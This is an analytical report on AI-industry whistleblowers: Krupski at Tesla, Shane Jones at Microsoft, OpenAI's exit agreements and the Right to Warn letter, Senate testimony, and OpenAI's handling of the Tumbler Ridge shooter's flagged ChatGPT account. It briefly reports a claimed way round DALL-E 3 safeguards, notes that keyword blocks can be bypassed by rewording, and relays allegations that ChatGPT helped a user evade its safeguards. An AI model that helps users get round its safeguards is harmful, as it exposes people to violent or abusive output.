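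The Dutch data protection authority, which covers Tesla's European headquarters, received Krupski's information and looked into the exposure of personal data. AIWI says that he also sent safety reports to US regulators. He brought two court cases and won both, with about £10,000 in compensation, although AIWI describes the legal dispute as ongoing. He has not found another job. Rulings on how a company treated an employee would not establish that its cars were unsafe, so the safety claims need separate evidence.

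AIWI makes a much larger claim about the cars themselves, that Krupski's reports "contributed to the recall of 2 million vehicles". But the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas using the system hit emergency vehicles or drove into the scenes where they had stopped. In June 2022, eleven months before Handelsblatt published anything from the files, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that normally comes before a recall. The recall took place in December 2023, seven months after the Handelsblatt stories.

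The recall also addressed a different problem from the main complaints in the files. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but issued a software update with more warnings and checks. Many of the leaked complaints were about cars speeding up or braking when they shouldn't.

Krupski may still have helped the investigation, since AIWI dates his case from 2021 and investigators could have used his information at any point over the next two years. But only an NHTSA document that relied on his material would show that he did. Without one, the crashes are enough to explain why the investigation began and why it ended in a recall, so AIWI's summary page gives him too much credit by listing the recall as an outcome of his case.

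### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, tested the company's AI image generator, Copilot Designer, although this was not his job. In late 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind the product. He also found that ordinary prompts could produce disturbing images. A request for pictures of a car accident, for example, could produce sexualised images of women beside the wreckage.

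Jones reported the problem inside Microsoft in December, and the company referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the post, and he did. OpenAI replied that it had investigated his report and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said it had proper internal channels for such concerns and appreciated employees who tested its technology.

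In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state. On 6 March he wrote to the FTC. He said he had spent three months urging Microsoft to take Copilot Designer down until it had better safeguards. Failing that, he wanted the company to warn users and change the app's age rating, which described it as suitable for everyone. The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action in response.

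Within days of the FTC letter and a CNBC report showing some of the images, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts Jones had used. Others still worked, including the one about car accidents, and Microsoft never withdrew the product. Jones was the only one of the four who stayed with his employer.

Microsoft had known about the problem since December but blocked those prompts only after journalists published the results, which suggests that publicity had more effect than the complaint alone. Blocking particular words stops people from repeating a published test, but a user who describes the same scene in other words may still get the same picture.

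### What an authority could check

When an employee can demonstrate a defect in a product, a regulator can examine it. FTC officials could have typed Jones's prompts into Copilot Designer, and NHTSA could compare crash records with data from the cars. Gebru's dispute was about whether a paper was good enough to publish and whether her employer had treated her fairly. No US agency was responsible for judging the paper, and deciding whether she had been treated fairly would not have made a language model any safer. Her case attracted thousands of signatures and a letter from Congress, but the resulting changes were to personnel and publishing policies.

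Poulson's case involved both kinds of concern. His objection to censorship was about policy, but the phone-number search was a feature that an official could have inspected. Senators who heard about it could only ask questions, whereas Google's privacy team had the authority to examine the project and could point to a rule the project had broken. An authority's powers may therefore matter as much as the kind of concern. NHTSA can order a carmaker to recall a defective vehicle, but in 2018 and 2020 there was no comparable regulator for search engines or language models.

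Four cases across three companies and several areas of law are too few to establish that employees get results when they report demonstrable defects and publicity when they dispute policy. Anyone could reproduce the defect Jones reported, yet the FTC took no visible action, which counts against the first part of that claim. The regulator was investigating Tesla before the leak appeared, so it would probably have acted without Krupski.

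The cases are also among the most famous of their kind. AIWI considered more than seventy cases before publishing studies of six named people. The six do not include Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. A better test would start with every complaint made to one regulator, including those that led to no action, and compare the outcomes for each type of complaint.

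Such a test would also have to account for how much the regulator needed an insider. Copilot Designer was open to the public, so a journalist with an account could have found the same images Jones did, whereas nobody outside Google could have tried the Dragonfly prototype.

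## What did former OpenAI staff disclose in 2024 and 2025, and what came of it?

OpenAI's contracts for departing staff stayed hidden because anyone who signed one also promised not to mention it. When the terms leaked in May 2024, OpenAI dropped most of them within a week. Former staff also made more serious claims about weak security, rushed testing and the company's priorities, but these had much less visible effect.

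### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its employees largely in equity, which vested in stages. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that departing employees could lose all their vested equity, which they had assumed was theirs, if they refused to sign a general release or signed it and later broke its terms. The release was a contract giving up legal claims against the company. Its non-disparagement and nondisclosure clauses also barred anyone who signed from ever criticising OpenAI or even admitting that the agreement existed.

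OpenAI staff had already agreed when they joined to keep inside information confidential, even if it was flattering. The exit papers mainly added a non-disparagement clause, which bans criticism of the company even if it is based only on newspaper reports.

Vox later obtained the documents. Under the separation letter, departing employees had 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their units, OpenAI's equivalent of shares, but in two cases the documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and got an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity".

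A company that wants a promise from a departing employee normally offers something new in return, such as severance pay. OpenAI instead threatened to take back vested equity, which employees had already earned, if they didn't agree. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

Most departing employees signed under pressure. One refused and found a lawyer, and OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future sales of them. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could usually sell their units only when it organised a sale, known as a tender offer. Someone excluded from every tender offer would keep their units but have no obvious way to sell them, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity. The founding documents of the company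 that held the equity allowed OpenAI to decide who could sell and to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the people who faced this choice. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his work included forecasting AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME gives a figure of about $2 million. Such estimates can easily differ because private companies have no daily share price.

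The paperwork indicated that Kokotajlo would lose his equity unless, within 60 days, he signed an agreement never to criticise OpenAI. He refused, which left him free to give his opinion of the company, but his original confidentiality agreement still prevented him from simply publishing what he had seen there.

He probably never lost the money. Someone who left in April had until at least the end of May to sign, and on 23 May OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled vested equity may therefore be true. But the threat alone had got most people to sign.

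### The reversal

Piper published her article on 17 May. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said the provision should never have been in the company's documents and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

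Vox then reported that Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents on 10 April 2023. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included in those documents without his knowledge. The signatures show that both men had the chance to read what they signed, though executives sometimes sign documents without reading them. But the people handling departures certainly knew about the 60-day condition, since they were quoting it to departing employees that spring.

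OpenAI went further on 23 May, when it sent former employees a memo confirming that their equity was safe and saying that it would not enforce their non-disparagement clauses, NBC Los Angeles reported. It also promised to remove such clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. It excluded those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior employees are more likely to have the bargaining power to get such a promise, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most.

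OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that the company didn't expect this to change. This was weaker than a promise, and one man had just received a letter telling him the opposite.

Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company. That reaction was probably a large part of why OpenAI moved so fast. Every current employee would eventually leave and face the same exit papers, which threatened their savings in a way that complaints about safety testing did not.

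### Leike, Sutskever and Aschenbrenner

The agreements became news because Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had just resigned. They led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, then publicly regretted it. On leaving, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", but a few days later he wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

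Once the exit terms were public, outsiders had reason to discount any friendly farewell from an OpenAI employee, because those who left in disagreement with the company's direction had a strong financial reason to write one or say nothing. Sutskever's farewell may still have been sincere.

OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but disbanded the team after about one year and moved some of its members elsewhere in the company. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI in February 2024, wrote in the *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". Altman said he was sad to see Leike go and that the company had more to do. OpenAI also announced a new safety and security committee. It could have answered the complaint about resources more directly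 by publishing its records of how much computing power the team had received.

More people left over the summer. In August, Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI lost expertise when they left, but they may not all have left in protest, since people also leave for other reasons, such as better offers.

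Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, for leaking information. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its model weights and research secrets from foreign spies, especially Chinese ones. He said he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and the HR department gave him an official warning for doing so.

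He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to outside researchers months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which he considered already public. He also said OpenAI told him that he was being fired instead of warned because of the security memo. OpenAI later told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with how he described its security.

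Both sides could be partly right. An employer may have a genuine complaint about a leaked document and still choose dismissal over a warning because the employee has annoyed management in some other way. OpenAI has not published the records of the decision, which would help to settle the question. Aschenbrenner's first equity was also about to vest. He says it was worth close to a million dollars and that OpenAI offered it to him if he signed the exit papers, which he declined to do.

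### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo helped to organise the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which came out on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

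The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not use non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity. They would set up a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would also support open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protected trade secrets.

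The fourth and most controversial principle was that companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should use a good anonymous process first once one existed, but wanted people to remain free to go to the public until then.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In June 2024 California had not yet passed SB 53, and no US law specifically required a developer to do a safety test or keep a promise to do one. The hypothetical tester who reported that the company had cut days from a promised test might therefore have been describing something dangerous but legal, and could have had little protection. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented the group without charge,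 said employees were "an important line of safety defence" that would disappear if they could not speak freely.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protections but thought the fourth principle was a serious mistake. He argued that leaks from leading AI companies could themselves be dangerous, and that the principle would leave each employee to decide what to disclose. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought those staff might go public later. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues included her in launch discussions, even though they knew she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

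Askell's experience shows that an employee can object forcefully inside the company and keep people's trust, but Achiam was worried about publication. The signatories had tried to address that worry by making publication a last resort, though the letter does not specify who would judge whether the earlier steps had failed. An employee who is sure that a launch is dangerous may see any decision to go ahead as a failure of the process.

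OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said staff already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A company hotline meets at most part of the second request, which included a way to raise concerns with regulators and an independent body. OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns.

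Signing does not seem to have ruined the named signatories' careers. AIWI records that Neel Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, where he runs a research team. Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project and Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, both non-profits. But most of those who signed by name had already left the companies, so their later careers are weak evidence of the risk for someone still employed there.

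### Were there any facts in it?

The letter contains no test results, dates or incidents. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) said readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed, and criticized signatories of such letters for rarely connecting their fears to particular products or decisions. It found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times report.

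Kokotajlo made that complaint, which concerned a "deployment safety board" that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new models before release. He said that Microsoft had run quiet trials of an updated Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some people at OpenAI thought it was using GPT-4, which had not yet been released. People told him that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, but did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

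In 2024, Microsoft flatly denied a second-hand account of tests it had run on Bing in India, but the denial was wrong. After an investigation by The New Yorker, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 there, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Madhyamam adds that the tests reportedly bypassed the joint board and went against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft's confirmation settles which model it used, but the claim that the tests lacked approval still depends on the investigation. That claim is far more believable now that Microsoft's denial has proved wrong.

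The signatories answered the charge of vagueness by saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving more detail. OpenAI's reversal in May freed most former staff to criticise the company, but not to reveal its secrets. Platformer accepted that the agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin. Nanda, however, wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and had signed because every company building such powerful technology should have these protections. His signature should therefore not count as evidence that either company was doing something dangerous.

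Confidentiality explains some of the vagueness but probably not all of it, since Saunders publicly gave the Senate a much more specific account three months later. He may have felt safer testifying to a committee than writing for a website, or had better legal advice by then.

### What the senators heard

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held its hearing on 17 September 2024. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) shows that the witnesses included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had voted to remove Altman, and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021. Saunders had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff.

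Saunders's most concrete claim was about security. He said that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass the access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so. An investigator could have checked his claim against the company's access settings and its list of known security flaws. The claim is consistent with Aschenbrenner's memo and with what technical staff had told Gladstone AI about their employers, but the three accounts may not be independent, because Gladstone's unnamed sources could have included Saunders or a close colleague.

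Saunders also testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" when testing for dangerous capabilities. He did not name a model whose tests OpenAI had cut short, so the senators had no specific case to check. He pointed out that the company's newest system, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but OpenAI had published much the same assessment when it released the model days earlier.

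Saunders asked for a clear government contact for AI employees, legal protection for those who used it, and mandatory outside testing of models before and after release. The subcommittee could hold hearings and propose laws, but it could not order OpenAI to fix its access controls or fine it for poor ones. It does not appear to have published any finding on whether Saunders was right about the controls. Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025.

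### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers reported the exit agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. This avoided the legal gap described in the Right to Warn letter. SEC rules already restrict agreements that discourage employees or investors from taking concerns to regulators, so the whistleblowers had to show only that the contracts discouraged reporting, not that AI was dangerous or that OpenAI had tested it badly.

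They followed up on 1 July with a letter asking the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce the rules swiftly and aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The complaint became public within two weeks. KKC, a whistleblower law firm, argued in its press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from taking legitimate safety concerns to federal regulators. The press release is advocacy, but the 60-day condition and the ban on mentioning the agreement were already well documented.

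Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said the SEC had responded to the complaint. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation, and the agency did not reply to the newspaper's questions. The SEC does not appear to have announced any case against OpenAI over the agreements since then. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have investigated and dropped the matter, or never investigated at all. OpenAI had also abandoned the most notorious terms before the complaint arrived, which left the SEC with mainly past conduct to punish.

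Grassley, whose office had given the Post the whistleblowers' letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators" (Grassley, 2024). His letter put more public pressure on OpenAI, but a senator cannot enforce the SEC's rules.

### The letter to the attorneys general

The next group of former employees turned to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could stop OpenAI's planned restructuring before it happened. OpenAI began as a non-profit, which controlled the company that sold its products. In late 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that would have ended this control. The non-profit was incorporated in Delaware and worked in California, and the attorney general of each state has powers to protect charities' assets from misuse.

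In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune reports that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them. Less than two weeks later, several of them, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Steven Adler, joined academics and others in an open letter asking the two attorneys general to protect the non-profit's control of the company.

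OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) contests Musk's version of the company's history with a longer excerpt of remarks he made in 2017, in which he discussed turning the non-profit into some form of corporation. This is a reasonable answer to Musk if he now objects to the same idea, but it doesn't answer the former employees, who were not part of that conversation and had relied on what OpenAI told them when they joined.

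In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all, saying it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. That October, the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring on conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the non-profit kept the power to appoint its board. A safety committee kept the power to halt model releases.

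The former employees got much of what they had asked for, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to that outcome. Both attorneys general were already examining the restructuring when the letter arrived, and Musk's lawsuit was also putting pressure on OpenAI. The letter depended very little on secrets. OpenAI's founding promises and restructuring plan were public, so the attorneys general could judge the legal question without an insider. The former employees could add first-hand evidence that people had joined OpenAI because they believed those promises.

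## What did OpenAI staff know before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and why were the police not told?

The former employees who criticised OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 mostly described dangers in general terms. In June 2025, some OpenAI staff were worried about one ChatGPT user and urged the company to tell the police about her. OpenAI banned her account but did not contact the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

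### From the flag to the shooting

Over several days that June, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated review system flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees discussed them. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

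After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not discover until after the shooting. If that is true, staff did not know before the shooting what she had typed there.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and finally herself. She also wounded more than two dozen people.

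Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, two days after the attack and told it about the second account. British Columbia's government complained that OpenAI had met its officials the day after the shooting without mentioning the flagged chats, but the source for this is only a summary by the news aggregator Particle News.

The public learned of the staff debate about ten days after the shooting, when The Wall Street Journal reported it, citing company sources. OpenAI then confirmed by email that it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. The sources and OpenAI agree that OpenAI's systems flagged the account, that staff considered alerting the authorities, and that the company banned the user without doing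 so.

### The rule OpenAI applied

OpenAI told the Journal that it would have alerted the police only if the conversations had shown a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A threat is credible if there is good reason to think the person means it and could carry it out, and imminent if the person is likely to act soon.

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI published a summary of its updated policy. Under this policy, a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and it can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement", but it doesn't have to. The policy that staff followed in June may have been worded differently.

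After the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. This suggests that reviewers had previously looked for those details when they applied the rule. Under such a test, a user who described shootings for days without naming a school or a date might not qualify, even if everyone who read the conversations thought she was dangerous.

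An attack eight months away isn't imminent in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly. In that case, the main fault was in the rule. Requiring imminent danger makes sense for an emergency call, when officers have to reach someone within hours. It is less suitable for a warning about a person who may be moving towards violence over months, when there is still time to investigate.

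### Why a company might set the bar high

OpenAI's stated reasons for caution were users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. Many people use ChatGPT to talk about things they would tell no one else, and some would stop if they thought the company might pass their words to the police. Novelists and angry teenagers also write about violence. Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms". He added that police had often failed to respond properly to the reports they did receive.

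OpenAI does not appear to have published how many accounts it flags or refers to the police. It reported more than 800 million users and 2.5 billion queries a day, and a person with direct knowledge of its safety operations told Mother Jones that flagged accounts were a tiny fraction of overall activity. If, for example, the system flagged one user in 100,000 over a year, OpenAI would have about 8,000 flagged accounts. If it referred them all and four of those users went on to attack someone, police would have to look into about 2,000 people for each attacker.

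This is a strong argument against referring every flagged account, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have proposed that. The relevant cases are the much smaller number in which employees have read the conversations and recommend a referral. It would be useful to know how many referrals they recommend in a year and how often managers reject them.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the police respond. An armed visit to a family's home can be frightening and dangerous. A threat assessment team, which brings together people trained in policing and mental health, can instead start by checking what schools, doctors and officers already know about the person.

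Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalisation, and police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire. Officers had once taken guns from the house and later returned them, although authorities said she did not use those guns in the attack. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this, and the police did not know about the chats. Someone who knew about both her history and the chats might have judged the danger quite differently.

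On the other hand, the authorities already had serious warnings about her and had not prevented the attack, so a call from OpenAI to the RCMP might have made no difference, though no one can know.

The ban did little to reduce the danger. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that OpenAI seemed to be trying to limit its own corporate risk. A threat assessment specialist said people often get around bans and carry on. A ban may be a sensible response to misuse of a product, but it also stops staff from seeing what the person does next, unless they find any new account.

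### Who made the decision?

Journalists give different accounts of who decided not to alert the police, even when they rely on the same Wall Street Journal report. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, wrote that the dozen employees debated the matter and "ultimately decided not to" alert the authorities, which suggests that the employees made the decision themselves. The Decoder and Mother Jones attribute it to the company's leaders.

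The second version seems more likely. Mother Jones also interviewed two AI experts with knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations, though it disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI's early statements fit either version, because they describe what the company concluded without naming anyone who took part.

The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) goes further, reporting that the employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". If those were the employees' own words, they thought the case met OpenAI's rule almost exactly, and the dispute was about the facts. If they instead thought Van Rootselaar was dangerous but not about to act, they were asking the company to go beyond its rule.

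On 2 September 2026, thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints that gave a more specific account (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the RCMP. They say Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. One plaintiff also alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Sam Altman ratified it. The plaintiff makes this last claim "on information and belief", which means believing it without claiming to know it first-hand.

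Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors played no part. There is some reason to believe his denial about Lehane, because it is specific and internal emails could disprove it. But Kwon was defending a decision by teams that report to him. In the statement Bond quotes, he doesn't say who made the decision, and he doesn't deny that the investigators recommended a referral.

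British Columbia's government sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 21 September, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The lawsuit cites the whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal for this claim, so it doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's report.

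In December, a newly public complaint alleged that OpenAI had rejected two recommendations to refer the account. The company replied that its reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", as EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports. Both statements could be true, since a reviewer might find no sign of an imminent plan and still recommend calling the police. The written recommendations and the replies to them would probably settle this, and the plaintiffs may be able to get them if the cases go ahead.

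OpenAI decided not to tell the police, whether or not Lehane was involved in that decision. The automated system had worked, employees had recognised a possible danger, and some of them had reported it to people with the power to act. There is no public evidence that OpenAI punished them. A better hotline or stronger protection from retaliation would probably have changed little, since management already had the warning. A different rule for police referrals might have changed the outcome, as might a requirement to consult someone outside the company before rejecting a recommendation from its own investigators.

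### Canada's response and the apology

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa in late February. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would make changes itself if the company did not make them very quickly. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national standard for when AI companies must alert the authorities.

OpenAI relaxed its referral criteria, brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help assess difficult cases, and set up a direct contact with the RCMP. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would have referred Van Rootselaar's June 2025 account to the police. This is in effect an admission that the old rules were too strict for this case, but it doesn't prove that the new ones work well. O'Leary wrote it after the shooting, and it is unknown how many harmless users OpenAI will now refer. Evan Solomon, Canada's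 AI minister, said the commitments "do not go far enough".

In a letter to the town dated 23 April, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account. He did not mention that employees had recommended contacting the police. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

In June 2025, no Canadian law required OpenAI to report the conversations. As of April 2026 the federal government had not introduced such a law, though a task force was due to make preliminary recommendations by the summer. California legislators had not yet passed SB 53 in June 2025, and it does not require developers to report a user's violent conversations. The employees were asking OpenAI to make a voluntary report. The company's new commitments are also voluntary, so it can withdraw them at any time.

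Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that works to identify AI risks. He told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He objected that the "only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. Since Marple describes no role in the June 2025 discussions, his comments are better evidence about self-regulation in general than about OpenAI's decision not to tell the police.

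Under a legal duty to report, the company would no longer choose the threshold for telling the police. But a company that faces penalties only for staying silent has a strong reason to report almost everyone. The law would have to define which threats count, and the police would need enough trained people to assess the reports.

### What the lawsuits have revealed

Families of seven victims had sued OpenAI and Altman in April, before the thirty witnesses and the province brought their cases. Eby blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had left a mediation process, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI asked the US court that month to dismiss the victims' cases so that courts in British Columbia could hear them. It argued that the cases raised questions about local policing, mental health care, firearms rules and schools,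 Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

OpenAI also tried to keep the conversations secret, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket order sealing them (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had cited the police investigation and privacy law, but Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. She allowed narrow redactions, including of guidance on making weapons.

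OpenAI's main legal argument, made public on 7 December, is that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The comparison helps OpenAI if Van Rootselaar never named a victim. It is weaker in another respect, because a therapist has to notice a threat during a session, whereas OpenAI had already flagged the account and had employees review it. The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the company owed anyone a warning.

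In documents filed the next day, the plaintiffs allege that Van Rootselaar had acted out the school attack dozens of times in exchanges with ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT helped her evade its safeguards. OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those totals don't rule out the plaintiffs' account, because a chatbot can refuse many requests and still answer others that it should have refused.

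Much of this evidence has little bearing on the decision in June 2025. Conversations on the second account can't show what employees had read before the ban, though they may show what ChatGPT did. The full logs could help separate the two, but on 8 December they were still not public while the parties negotiated over what to seal.

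## What have insiders reported since 2025?

Much of what insiders have disclosed since early 2025 came from people who spoke to journalists anonymously, as did news of the Tumbler Ridge debate. Most of these disclosures concerned a particular product or team. In 2026, several people also left their jobs and publicly explained why under their own names. They reached far larger audiences, but they mostly gave opinions about where the industry is heading.

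### Sixteen anonymous cases

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarises 16 disclosures that reached the press between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI had been tracking 30 anonymous cases and kept the ones it thought were about AI safety. These 16 and the six named cases make up 22 of the 70 or more that AIWI considered.

In its overview, AIWI attributes six of the sixteen to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list has seven about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic. Neither count shows which company is the most dangerous. Journalists write about OpenAI more than about almost any other company, so it would have more leaks than its rivals even if it were no worse run. None of the sixteen is about Google DeepMind, which may have fewer problems or staff who talk to reporters less.

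Some of the cases are only loosely about safety. One concerns slow progress on Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centres. In another, four people said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's harm to the economy. A departing OpenAI economist, Tom Cunningham, wrote that his team was torn between rigorous work and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". One source, who said that xAI's $200 million Pentagon contract "came out of nowhere", was a former Pentagon contracting official rather than an insider.

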